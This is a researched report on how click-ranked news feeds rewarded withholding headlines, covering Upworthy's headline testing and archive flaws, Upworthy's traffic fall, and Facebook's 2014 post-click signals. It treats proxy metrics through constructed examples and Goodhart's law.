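# Clickbait in click-ranked news feeds, platform countermeasures, and the comparison with chatbot flattery and teasers

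## Why ranking by clicks rewards headlines that withhold information

Clickbait is a headline that attracts clicks by withholding what the story says or by exaggerating it. In *All the News That's Fit to Click*, an essay on the economics of online news, Munger (2019) reports that Merriam-Webster added the word in 2015 and traced its first use to 2010. He compares clickbait with headlines from the late nineteenth century, when cheap paper and high-volume presses let big-city newspapers sell single copies instead of subscriptions, and publishers designed headlines to grab as much attention as possible.

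In the 2010s, publishers competed for readers in the feed, a scrolling list of posts that software orders for each user. According to Munger, 68% of American adults used Facebook by 2016, and 74% of those users did so every day. Facebook's News Feed showed stories from many publishers together and gave more space to those that drew clicks. Headlines that told readers little did well, and Facebook changed its ranking in 2014, 2016 and 2017 to push them down.

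*Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016), a notice from two Facebook researchers, divided clickbait into headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate. The first kind leaves out information that readers need to understand what the article contains. For example, "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" omits who tripped and what happened. The second kind overstates the story so that readers expect something the article does not deliver, as in "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", when apples harm only people who eat too many every day.

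Some researchers define clickbait more narrowly. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish-language news, counts only headlines and teasers that deliberately omit some information to raise curiosity, and treats sensationalism separately. The apples headline, which misstates more than it omits, would arguably fall outside that definition.

Under either definition, an honest headline may still arouse curiosity. Every headline leaves out most of its story, and a good one often makes people want the rest. An invented headline such as "Council votes to close three of the city's nine libraries" reports the news and leaves residents wanting to know which three, whereas "You won't believe what the council just did" arouses curiosity by withholding the news. Peysakhovich and Hendrix's test is whether the reader can tell what the article is about before clicking. Deliberate omission is a harder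 standard to apply, because an outsider can see what a headline lacks but can only guess why.

### How a click-trained feed works

An impression is one showing of a link to one person. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click, so a link with 1,000 impressions and 50 clicks has a rate of 5%. A click-trained feed logs impressions and clicks, uses them to predict each new post's click-through rate, and ranks posts by those predictions.

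*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes software that chose which article to highlight for each visitor in the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page. Each record in the data held the article shown, some information about the article and the visitor, and whether the visitor clicked. The software scored a click as 1 and no click as 0. An article's expected score was therefore its click-through rate, so choosing the article with the highest expected score meant choosing the one most likely to be clicked.

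New articles are hard to rank because they have no click history. The log also doesn't record how readers would have responded to articles they weren't shown. One simple remedy is to show a random article with a small probability, ε, and otherwise show the one with the best estimated click-through rate. Li and colleagues improved on this by letting the software apply what it had learned from similar articles and similar readers. Their example was a teenage boy, who is more likely to click on a story about iPods than on one about retirement plans. Their method drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored such information. They measured success only by clicks, not by whether visitors finished the article or thought it worth their time.

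Facebook's ranking was never this simple, but clicks had the same effect there. In *News Feed FYI*, which announced a ranking change to reduce clickbait, El-Arini and Tang (2014) acknowledged that posts with uninformative headlines tend to get many clicks, and that Facebook therefore showed them to more people and higher up. Facebook still uses predicted clicks. According to *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description that its parent company Meta updated in June 2026, the software scores about 500 posts for each user on many predictions. One is how likely the user is to click a link that leads off Facebook, which the software estimates partly from the share of such links the user clicked in the previous 14 days. The software now also predicts how long the user will stay on the other site.

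The effect compounds when readers also share what they read. Felix Salmon, a financial writer, calculated an example in *Viral math* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014). Suppose an article has 1,000 page views, 1% of readers share it, each sharer has 100 friends, and 10% of those friends click. Multiplying the last three figures gives 0.1, so each round of sharing brings in a tenth as many readers as the round before, and the article gains about 110 extra views in total. Doubling both the sharing rate and the click rate raises the product to 0.4 and the extra views to about 660. If the product is above 1, each round brings in more readers than the last.

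Salmon then added a fourth factor, the chance that a shared link appears in a friend's feed at all, because Facebook did not show each link to all of a person's friends. That chance rose with the click rate, because Facebook took clicks as a sign of what its users wanted to see. The click rate therefore counted twice, since it affected both how many friends saw the link and how many of those friends clicked on it. If the chance of appearing rose in proportion to the click rate, doubling the click rate would quadruple the product.

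### Why readers click before they can judge

The usual explanation for the appeal of withheld information comes from a review of curiosity research, *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994), which proposed that curiosity is a form of deprivation that arises when people perceive a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Loewenstein wanted the theory to explain several features that earlier work had neglected: curiosity is intense, it passes quickly, it goes together with impulsive behavior, and satisfying it tends to disappoint. Clicking a headline takes almost no time or effort, so a strong, brief impulse can prompt it, and any disappointment comes after the feed has logged the click.

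Writers on the media adopted the idea as the "curiosity gap", the distance a reader feels between what they know and what a headline hints at, which a click promises to close. The gap has to be the right size. A person who knows nothing about a subject cannot tell what is missing, as *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* explains, and a person who knows nearly everything has little left to be curious about. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, cite trivia experiments in which people were most curious about an answer when they were 45% to 55% confident in their own guess. The red-carpet headline fits this pattern because it gives the setting and the fall but leaves out the name.

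*An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* reports that many researchers do not accept the theory's claim that curiosity is unpleasant, although the idea of a knowledge gap has continued to guide their work. The dispute makes little difference to a publisher, because a click looks the same in the log whether the reader wanted to relieve discomfort or was enjoying the anticipation.

Vague headlines do not always attract more interest than plain ones. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected nine earlier results from laboratory and field experiments that compared curiosity-gap headlines with plain summaries. The curiosity style significantly reduced readers' interest in three, significantly increased it in two, and had no statistically significant effect in four. A click-trained feed can still favor withholding even if it does not work on average, because the feed promotes the particular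 headlines that draw clicks and shows the others to fewer people. The vague headlines that reach a large audience are therefore mostly the ones that succeeded.

Readers mostly cannot judge a news story before they click on it. Economists call news an experience good, meaning that people learn its quality only by consuming it. Before clicking, a reader has only the headline, perhaps a picture, and whatever they know about the publisher. Knowledge of the publisher matters with a subscription newspaper, because a reader who feels cheated can choose not to renew. Munger argues that social media weakened this check. Publishers on Facebook could not bundle their stories, so each story competed alone against everything else in the feed, and the counts of likes and shares beside a link partly replaced the publisher's reputation. Munger offers this as theory, without new data.

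Facebook had some evidence that people's clicks differed from their preferences. El-Arini and Tang reported that when the company surveyed people about what they wanted to see, respondents preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before clicking through 80% of the time. The announcement gives no sample size or question wording, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The preference is still telling because Facebook's own ranking was giving more room to headlines that withheld this information.

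### A constructed example

The following invented numbers show how clicks and reader satisfaction can diverge. A feed has two stories to rank and shows each to 1,000 people. A reader counts as satisfied if they are glad they clicked after reading the story.

| | Headline A (withholds) | Headline B (informs) |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 50 |
| Click-through rate | 10% | 5% |
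| Satisfied readers | 20 | 40 |
| Satisfied share of those who clicked | 20% | 80% |

Ranking by clicks picks A, but ranking by satisfied readers picks B. The number of satisfied readers per impression is the click-through rate multiplied by the share of clickers who end up satisfied, which is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 for A and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for B. Ranking by clicks uses only the click-through rate. The two rankings would agree if the satisfied share were the same for every headline. They disagree here because A has twice B's click-through rate but only a quarter of B's satisfied share.

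Judging headlines only by the share of clicking readers they satisfy would also be a mistake. A headline that drew 10 clicks per 1,000 impressions and satisfied 9 of those readers would have a share of 90%, which is higher than B's, but it would produce only 9 satisfied readers compared with B's 40.

The rates in the table are far higher than real ones. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found an average click-through rate of 1.33% in pilot data from Upworthy, a publisher known for testing its headlines. Dividing every count of clicks and satisfied readers by ten would make the example more realistic without changing either ranking.

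A real feed lacks the row for satisfied readers. Clicks are easy to count and arrive within seconds, but the feed can't measure satisfaction directly. So it uses clicks as a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the thing wanted. This is reasonable as long as clicks rise and fall with satisfaction, and people do click more on stories that interest them.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people start using it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. In the original wording, which Steele (1999) repeats in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a pattern found in the data will tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele stresses that the pattern can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when somebody collected the data. Clicks are a fair sign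 of interest, but they become a worse one when publishers write headlines to collect clicks rather than to tell people what a story contains. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which such a breakdown can happen.

### Misjudged posts and changed posts

Ranking by clicks can cause two separate problems. The table shows one of them. Nobody wrote either of the two existing headlines with the ranking in mind, but the feed ranks the wrong one first. A better measure would fix this immediately because B is already available to promote.

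Producer-side gaming occurs when publishers change their posts because of the ranking. Salmon described it in early 2014 as a way of sending Facebook a false message about which stories its users wanted to read. Suppose the publisher of B sees A placed higher and rewrites B's headline in the same manner. The new version draws 100 clicks but satisfies only 25 readers, because some of the people the story would have suited no longer recognize it as something for them. The feed can now satisfy at most 25 readers per 1,000 impressions, instead of the earlier 40, however it orders the two posts. A better ranking can help only by giving the publisher a reason to write the informative headline again, which takes time and depends on whether the publisher notices and believes the change.

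*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), a mathematical model of creators who compete for an audience, shows that ranking by engagement, such as clicks, watch time and comments, gets the most engagement possible out of any fixed set of content. Once creators adapt to it, the same ranking can do worse than alternatives such as ranking by quality. Testing a new ranking on old posts can't show how publishers would adapt to it, because they wrote those headlines under the old ranking. Li and colleagues tested their software this way, by replaying logged traffic, and proved the method reliable on the assumption that the logged events all come from one unchanging distribution. That assumption was easier to accept at Yahoo, where human editors picked the pool of articles, than on a network where any publisher could post.

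## 2012 to 2013: Upworthy and the testing of headlines

Eli Pariser and Peter Koechley founded Upworthy in March 2012 to win large audiences for "stuff that matters". Its writers searched the web for videos and posts, often about social issues, that they thought would be more popular with better promotion, and built new articles around them. In one early success, the founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...". The video drew 17 million views, according to Aubin Le Quéré and Matias. The new caption sets up a story without revealing its outcome.

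The number of views does not show how much the new caption helped, because the video might have spread under the old one too. Upworthy built a testing system to compare headlines for every article it published.

### From 25 drafts to one headline

As the first step, Upworthy required staff to write 25 headlines for every story. In a 2012 slide deck quoted in Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), Upworthy explained that writers would run out of obvious ideas and become desperate, which would make them more inventive: "#24 will suck. Then #25 will be a gift from the headline gods".

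Editors chose a few of the drafts for an A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions of something to random groups of people and compares their responses. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, reconstructed the procedure from company records and interviews with current and former employees. Editors combined each headline with a picture, and sometimes a short excerpt, into what they called a package. When a visitor opened a page on Upworthy's site, the software picked one package at random and placed it among the suggestions for what to read next. It counted how many visitors received each package and how many clicked on it. The site ran only one test at a time.

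Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when they thought they had seen enough. If the results disappointed them, they could write new packages and test again. Otherwise they chose one package, usually the one with the highest click-through rate, and showed it to every visitor from then on.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reprints the results of two tests. The first compared three headlines for a story about gas drilling in New York. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions, a click-through rate of 0.56%. "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes" got 19 from 2,639, or 0.72%. A third headline, which presented Yoko Ono as all that stood between New York and disaster, got 34 from 2,734, or 1.24%.

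In the second test, the headline "If You Have An Older Brother, There's A Bigger Chance You're Gay" revealed the story's main fact and had a click-through rate of 1.0%. The other headline advertised a cartoon that would calm anyone afraid of gay people, but did not reveal what was in it. Its click-through rate was 2.9%.

The difference in the second test is far too large to be luck, but many of Upworthy's tests must have been less clear. The median package received about 3,100 impressions. At a click-through rate of 1%, that is 31 clicks, and chance alone would often move the count by five or six in either direction. The gap between 15 and 19 clicks in the New York test is therefore almost no evidence that one headline was better. Upworthy did not work out in advance how many visitors a test needed, and editors who can stop a test whenever they like will sometimes stop while a headline is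 ahead by luck. The dashboard showed a figure labeled "significance", but Upworthy calculated it with its own formula, which its engineers kept changing.

The tests ran on Upworthy's own site, where many visitors had just arrived from a link on social media. They therefore measured how headlines performed with people who were already reading Upworthy, not with people scrolling through Facebook. Staff told Matias and colleagues that the mix of visitors could change from day to day. If a story about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans might make up most of the next test's participants.

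Even so, testing gave editors information they would have struggled to get otherwise. Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of headlines whose click-through rates had differed significantly and asked which was catchier. The respondents, who were ordinary readers, did no better than guessing, though Upworthy's editors may have judged better. In 2024 the same researchers trained language models on past results, and the best model picked the winner in 47% of tests, compared with 33% for random guessing.

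### The Upworthy Research Archive

Researchers can study these tests because Good Worldwide, which merged with Upworthy in 2017, shared the records. The archive covers 32,487 tests between January 24, 2013 and April 30, 2015, with 150,817 packages, 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. Some studies give the number of tests as 22,743, which is the size of the largest of three random subsets. The archive's creators reserved that subset for confirming hypotheses that researchers had already formed on a smaller one.

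In the 17,681 tests that Ye and colleagues classed as headline tests, editors compared an average of 4.37 headlines, and half of the tests had exactly four. If writers kept to the rule of 25, editors threw out about five of every six drafts before any reader saw them, and clicks decided only among the rest. Most people who saw the tested headlines did not click. Nieman Lab gives a median click-through rate of 1.07% and reports that 99% of headlines stayed below 6%.

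About a fifth of the archive has a serious flaw. Matias (2024) explains that two outside researchers noticed tests in which some packages had received many more impressions than others, which random display should not produce. The problem ran from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014. The likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages so that a busy site does not have to rebuild them for each visitor. The cache apparently stored a page containing one package, gave it to every visitor until the copy expired, and then did the same with the next package. Each package would then have had its own stretch of time instead of a random share of the visitors. If the people who came at noon differed from those who came at one o'clock, the test would have mixed up the effects of headline and audience.

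In a December 2024 correction, Matias and colleagues counted 7,004 suspect tests, 22% of the total, and advised leaving them out of causal research. Matias had contacted seven teams that had used the archive for such research, and when they repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, none of their results changed materially. This is unsurprising for findings that rest on many thousands of tests, but the result of any single test from those months deserves much less trust.

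The months affected by the flaw include the peak of Upworthy's traffic, so its editors may have been choosing headlines from unsound comparisons while the audience grew. The tests would still have revealed a very large difference between two headlines, but precise testing probably wasn't the main reason for the growth of late 2013.

### When vague headlines won

Earlier studies of curiosity-gap headlines had produced conflicting results. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected this was because researchers had sorted headlines into two kinds, even though headlines vary by degree in how much information they give. They therefore scored each headline for concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what it describes.

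The score uses existing ratings of individual words, made by people on a scale from 0 to 5. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. A headline's score is the average rating of its words, excluding common ones such as "the" and counting any name of a person, place or organization as 5. To check the method, the researchers asked 176 people to rate 320 headlines directly. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.61, which is good, but the score can still be far off for individual headlines.

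They then compared headlines within the same test, and only where the picture was the same, which left 35,910 headlines in 8,977 tests. They seem to have excluded the period with the faulty cache, since they started from 17,867 tests in the confirmatory subset, close to the number that remains without those months.

The effect of concreteness turned out to depend on the other headlines in the test:

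| Average concreteness of the headlines in a test | Share of tests | Which headlines drew more clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | The more concrete ones |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | About 40% | No significant difference |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | The vaguer ones |

Headlines could therefore lose clicks by being too vague or too detailed. Too much detail was much more common, even at Upworthy, which was famous for vague headlines.

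The gains were small. For the most concrete tests, the researchers' model predicts a click-through rate of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one. For the vaguest tests, it predicts 0.86% for the vaguer headline and 0.91% for the more concrete one. Even where vagueness helped most, it added about 11 clicks per 10,000 impressions. In a typical Upworthy test that would be three or four clicks per package, too few for an editor to distinguish from chance. These are averages, and a particular pair of headlines could differ by much more, as the pair in the cartoon test did.

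A headline can also be concrete without telling readers what the story contains. "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got" mentions people and a baby, which are easy to picture, but withholds the point of the video. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias themselves point out that everyone in the tests was visiting Upworthy and so may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines.

Two other studies of the archive looked at wording more broadly. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found that general wording and third-person pronouns were associated with more clicks. Both fit the idea of a curiosity gap, since readers may have to click to learn who "she" or "they" refers to. But longer headlines also drew more clicks, which seems to conflict with the view that saying less works better. Upworthy's style may explain the combination. Many of its headlines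 had two sentences, the first describing a scene in some detail and the second withholding the ending. For example, a headline about a conservative activist who challenged a foreign president ended with "It Didn't Go So Well."

Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested many headline features that earlier research or industry advice had recommended. Wording affected clicks, but the research and advice were not always a useful guide to whether a feature would raise or lower them. A simple rule such as "leave something out" would also be unreliable if, as the concreteness results suggest, omitting details helps a detailed headline but hurts one that is already vague.

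Nieman Lab describes an analysis in which each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, for example from 1.00% to about 1.02%. The effect was stronger in Upworthy's early days than later, which Nieman Lab attributes to other publishers learning the same tricks and readers growing tired of them.

### Shares and imitators

Upworthy's stories also spread unusually well after people had clicked on them. In his CJR article, Salmon discusses a chart in which readers shared Upworthy's articles roughly ten times as often as anyone else's. He attributed this partly to the company publishing only a couple of hundred articles a month and working hard on each. Matias and colleagues repeat a stronger claim from late 2013, that people shared Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined. Because Upworthy published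 so little, this claim is more plausible for average shares per article than for total shares.

The sharing suggests that clickbait does not always disappoint readers. Many of Upworthy's readers must have liked what they found, because people who feel cheated by a story have little reason to pass it on to their friends. But Salmon argued that Facebook's ranking inflated the number of shares, because links that drew clicks reached more people who might then share them.

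Other sites, including ViralNova and Distractify, soon began using the same kind of headline. Munger explains this rapid imitation with the theory of contestable markets, which the economist William Baumol and his coauthors developed with airlines in mind. A market is contestable if firms can enter and leave freely, if newcomers have the same technology as established firms, and if entry requires no investment that a firm cannot recover. Newcomers can then engage in what Baumol called "hit-and-run" competition, in which they copy a profitable product, take part of the profit, and leave once the profit has gone.

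Online news in the 2010s came close to meeting these conditions. Website software cost almost nothing, and publishers could buy articles from freelancers without long-term commitments. Munger points out that starting a national media company in California required no license or training, while becoming a barber there required 1,500 hours of training and an exam. Because reputation counted for less on Facebook, established publishers also lost their usual protection against newcomers.

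Upworthy was especially easy to copy. It needed staff and software to test its headlines, but it published the winners, so rivals could imitate them without testing. Banerjee and Urminsky's results imply that some imitations would have failed, but articles were so cheap to produce that not every imitation had to work.

The evidence for Munger's account is mostly indirect. He cites government figures in which the number of American internet firms rose from about 6,000 in 2007 to 15,000 in 2018, but these do not include a count of firms copying Upworthy. The theory also has a mixed record, since the airline industry consolidated instead of attracting many small competitors. If Munger is right, though, Upworthy would have lost part of its audience to imitators even if Facebook had never changed its ranking.

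### The fall in traffic

Upworthy's audience shrank faster than it had grown. NPR reported in 2017, based on the company's internal numbers and Google Analytics, that the site had 87 million monthly visitors at its peak in late 2013. It had 68 million in December 2013, 49 million in January 2014, and about 20 million by November 2014.

Facebook's campaign against clickbait, which people often blame for this collapse, came too late to explain all of it. Facebook announced its first update against clickbait headlines in August 2014. Upworthy had already lost 38 million monthly visitors by January 2014, out of a total loss of 67 million by November.

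An earlier change is a more likely cause of the first fall. In December 2013 Facebook said it would show "high-quality" articles more prominently in the feed, without explaining how it judged quality. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*, an early report on the losses, quotes that announcement. Munger instead dates a penalty for deceptive headlines to November 2013. Digiday's version is more reliable because it was written at the time and quotes Facebook directly. The quoted words concern the quality of articles and don't mention headlines.

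If the December change was responsible, other publishers that depended on Facebook should have suffered too, and several did. Digiday gives these figures from comScore, a company that measures web audiences:

| Publisher | Change in monthly visitors, November 2013 to January 2014 |
|---|---|
| Upworthy | −51% |
| Elite Daily | −47% |
| Vice | −22% |
| BroBible | −17% |
| Huffington Post | −16% |
| BuzzFeed | +15% |

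ComScore counted far fewer visitors than Upworthy did, 14 million in November 2013, so its totals can't be compared directly with those NPR reported. Upworthy's own count fell by a similar proportion, 44%, over the same two months. A comScore executive told Digiday that the season might have had some effect but would not explain drops of 30%.

BuzzFeed, which also relied heavily on social media, was an exception and grew. So did TheBlaze, which Digiday described as an Upworthy clone. A general cut in Facebook's traffic to viral publishers would have hurt both. A ranking that favored some publishers' articles over others' might explain the difference, but so might a change in readers' tastes, and Digiday thought people might be tiring of this kind of story.

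Another of Digiday's figures is harder to explain by a change in the feed. Facebook sent Upworthy and Elite Daily much less traffic in January than in December, yet the share of their visitors who came from Facebook stayed about the same. If Facebook supplied 60 of every 100 visitors and then sent half as many, while other traffic held steady, its share would drop to 43% (30 of 70). A steady share means that the other traffic fell too. This could still have begun with Facebook, if people who found a story there then emailed it to friends or posted it elsewhere, but it could also mean that interest was falling everywhere at once.

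Upworthy at first denied that Facebook was to blame. A spokesperson told Digiday that the company saw no evidence of a change in traffic from Facebook, and that November and December had been a spike. This defense weakened as the decline continued. According to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014), comScore counted 10.7 million visitors in April, the fewest since the previous August. That count must come from a different series than Digiday's, because a 51% fall from Digiday's 14 million would have left only about 7 million in January. Pariser now said that the decline was both Upworthy's fault and its choice.

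By 2017 Pariser had changed his account, telling NPR that content like Upworthy's had declined in the feed largely because Facebook wanted to promote its own content. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company had made its changes because users wanted them, particularly the reduction of clickbait and sensationalism. Neither company was neutral, since Upworthy still depended on Facebook for readers in 2014 and had reason not to quarrel with it publicly, while Facebook had reason to present every change as a service to its users.

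Facebook's December change probably contributed to the first fall, given the timing and the losses at similar sites. How much it contributed is unknown, because nobody outside Facebook could compare Upworthy's traffic under the old and new rankings, and losing readers to imitators would have had much the same effect on traffic. The further drop to 20 million is also hard to explain. It had begun by April 2014, but the period also includes the months after August, when Facebook started to demote the kind of headline Upworthy had made famous.

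## 2014: Facebook's first clickbait update, based on what readers did after clicking

On August 25, 2014, Facebook announced that it would start considering what people did after clicking a link when deciding how widely to show it. The announcement, by El-Arini and Tang, defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that encourages people to click "without telling them much information about what they will see". This definition covers headlines that withhold information but not headlines that exaggerate, while Facebook's 2016 notice covered both.

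Facebook accepted part of the blame, since its own ranking had promoted these posts for their clicks. El-Arini and Tang warned that over time clickbait could drown out posts from friends and from Pages, the public profiles that publishers post from. In the survey they cited, people preferred informative headlines 80% of the time. The phrase "of the time" suggests that this figure is a share of choices between headlines rather than a share of respondents.

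Facebook could not survey its users about every link, so it chose two post-click signals (measures of what readers do after clicking) that it could record automatically.

### Time away and reactions per click

One signal was how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link. Facebook took time spent reading as a sign that they had found something valuable, and took many people coming straight back to the feed as a sign that they had not found what they wanted.

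The other signal was how many people discussed or shared a link compared with how many clicked it. A story with many clicks but few likes or comments had probably disappointed its readers. In this report, "reaction rate" means the number of likes, comments and shares per 100 clicks.

Neither signal depends on the wording of the headline, as Nieman Lab pointed out at the time. Facebook therefore did not need a list of suspicious phrases, which publishers could have learned to avoid, and the same method could work in any language. But Facebook defined clickbait by what a headline leaves out, and measured how readers received the article. A post with a vague headline would therefore do well on both signals if people loved the video it linked to, and one with a clear headline might do badly if the article was dull.

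Post-click signals also arrive late. Facebook can't learn from a new post's signals until some people have clicked on it and returned, and by then the publisher has already had their visits. A platform can shorten the delay by judging new posts partly on the publisher's earlier ones. Facebook did not say whether it did this, but it expected the losses to fall on "a small set of publishers" who frequently posted such links, and to appear over the next few months.

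The announcement's second change gave readers more information before they clicked. Facebook would favor posts in its link format, which displayed a picture, a headline and often the beginning of the article, over links in photo captions or status updates. In Facebook's studies, posts in the link format received twice as many clicks as links in photo captions. Publishers could therefore tell readers more without losing traffic, although the link format's larger clickable area, which was easier to use on a phone, may explain part of the difference.

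### How the signals can reverse a ranking

The earlier constructed example, in which headline A satisfied 20 readers and headline B satisfied 40, shows what the update could do. The table adds invented figures for what readers do after clicking.

| | Headline A (withholds) | Headline B (informs) |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 50 |
| Readers who stay away for a while | 30 | 36 |
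| Share of clicking readers who stay away | 30% | 72% |
| Likes, comments and shares | 3 | 5 |
| Reaction rate (per 100 clicks) | 3 | 10 |

Staying away from Facebook is only a rough sign that a reader was satisfied. Ten of A's readers stay away because they are still looking for what the headline promised, and four of B's satisfied readers find what they need at once and go back.

Suppose the feed multiplies each headline's click-through rate by the share of clicking readers who stay away from the feed. A scores 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 and B scores 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.036, so B moves into first place. Because A has twice B's click-through rate, B ranks first only if the share of readers who stay away is less than half as large for A as for B. If 50% of A's readers stayed away, A would score 0.050 and stay first.

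The reaction rate can reverse the order too. Multiplying the click-through rate by reactions per click gives 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003 for A and 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 for B. Clicks cancel out, leaving only reactions per impression. A feed that gave the reaction rate this much weight would no longer reward clicks, and publishers would have reason to pursue likes and shares instead.

Facebook did not publish a formula or the size of the penalty, so publishers could not tell from the announcement whether a headline that withheld information would now rank below an informative one or just beat it by less. Suppose the feed ranked posts by click-through rate and cut the score by 40% for any post with a poor record after the click. A withholding headline with a 10% click-through rate would fall to 6% and still rank above an informative one with 5%.

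### Short news, slow pages and padded articles

The first objection came on the day of the announcement, when Matt Galligan of Circa, a service that published very short news reports, wrote on Twitter that Circa's "whole goal is brevity but we're not click bait". In the data, a reader who learns everything from a hundred words and returns to Facebook after ten seconds looks much like one who felt cheated.

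Digiday (2014) listed other publishers with the same worry. Stories at Quartz, a business site, typically ran about 400 words, and For the Win, a sports site owned by USA Today, aimed for 300 or fewer. The Onion, a satire site, had recently run a 153-word story. Even sites known for long articles published brief posts for much of the day.

In the constructed example, suppose headline B led to a very short report. Of its 40 satisfied readers, 20 might return at once, leaving 20 who stay away. B's score would fall to 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020, below A's 0.030, and the feed would again put the withholding headline first, even though B had satisfied as many readers as before.

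Chartbeat, a company that measures how long people read web pages, replied in *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes* (2014) that publishers of short news would be fine. It reported that most page views on the internet get less than 15 seconds of attention, whether the article is long or short. Facebook had said it was looking for people who came "straight back", so Chartbeat thought that the time cutoff was probably short and that a short article that delivered what its headline promised would very likely pass.

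Chartbeat sold measurements of reading time, so it stood to gain if publishers came to care about them. Its guess that the cutoff was low was still sensible, because a high cutoff would have classed most of the web as clickbait. But a low cutoff misses clickbait that holds readers slightly longer. If Facebook counted only returns within five seconds, for example, a misleading article could avoid being counted by keeping its readers for six.

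Later data give Chartbeat some support. Pew Research Center (2016) examined visits to 30 news organizations in September 2015 and found that people who came from Facebook on cellphones spent an average of 51 seconds on shorter articles and 107 seconds on longer ones. Neither average suggests an immediate return to Facebook, but a few visits of several minutes could raise the average even if many readers came straight back. Pew also left out articles of 100 words or fewer, where Galligan's problem would be worst.

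Time away from Facebook can also overstate how much readers valued an article. A slow page adds seconds when nobody is reading, although if people give up and return to Facebook, the short visit can count against an article with an honest headline. Someone who closes an article in annoyance and puts the phone down doesn't come straight back either, so the visit looks longer than it was. Publishers can also keep withholding information after the click. If a headline promises a celebrity's name and the article gives it only after 15 paragraphs, readers may spend two minutes scrolling and then feel worse than if they had left immediately.

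Facebook addressed some of these problems in April 2016, when it began to predict how long each user would spend on an article after clicking. According to Facebook's *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016), the company would start counting only once the page had fully loaded, and would look at time "within a threshold" so that long articles did not gain an accidental advantage. With a one-minute cap, for instance, an article that people read for five minutes would earn no more credit than one they read for one. Such a cap removes most of the reward for extra length, but a padded article that keeps people searching for a full minute would still earn the maximum.

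### Clickbait that people share

The reaction rate was meant to identify articles that people opened but did not care to discuss. Upworthy was an obvious problem for this measure because readers shared its stories unusually often. If headline A had been an Upworthy story with a total of 12 likes, comments and shares from its 100 clicks, its reaction rate of 12 would have exceeded B's 10, even though the headline withheld just as much information.

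Upworthy, which many people considered the worst offender, expected to do well on time away from Facebook too. A spokeswoman told Digiday that the company welcomed Facebook's focus on time and that its visitors spent well over 100 million "attention minutes" a month on its stories. Many of those stories were videos, which keep people on a page while they watch, so Upworthy had some reason to think the update would spare it.

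Whether Upworthy was typical depends on how often people share clickbait in general. *The Antecedents and Rebroadcast Consequences of Clickbait* (Mukherjee, Dutta and Mani, 2019) examined this using 17,943 articles that 25 publishers had posted on Twitter. Five paid workers rated each headline on a four-point scale from "not clickbaiting" to "heavily clickbaiting", and the most common rating decided whether the headline counted as clickbait. About 21% of headlines did, ranging from 5% at ABC News in the United States to 63% at BuzzFeed. The researchers then counted each article's retweets by searching Twitter for its address.

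In a simple comparison, clickbait articles received 89 fewer retweets on average than other articles. But clickbait is more common for some subjects and publishers than for others, and celebrity gossip might get fewer retweets than politics under any headline. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each article was to have a clickbait headline, given its topic, emotional tone, headline length and type of publisher. They then paired 3,833 clickbait articles with non-clickbait articles that had nearly the same estimated likelihood.

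In the matched groups, clickbait articles averaged 74.75 retweets, about 45% fewer than the 137.10 for other articles. The difference was 68.71 retweets after the researchers also adjusted for the publisher's number of followers and the other characteristics. De Bruyn, Mukherjee and Dutta reached the same conclusion in a later version of the work, *Did Clickbait Crack the Code on Virality?*, and added an experiment in which clickbait often led participants to suspect manipulation and think less of the publisher. This may explain why people are reluctant to share it.

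If the same holds on Facebook, the reaction rate should count against the average clickbait headline. If clickbait also drew twice as many clicks, it would get only a little over a quarter as many shares per click as other articles. Mukherjee and colleagues could not calculate this because they had no data on clicks. *Click me…!*, a study of likes, comments and shares on Facebook itself, had no click-through rates either, and only Facebook could compute the ratio it was using.

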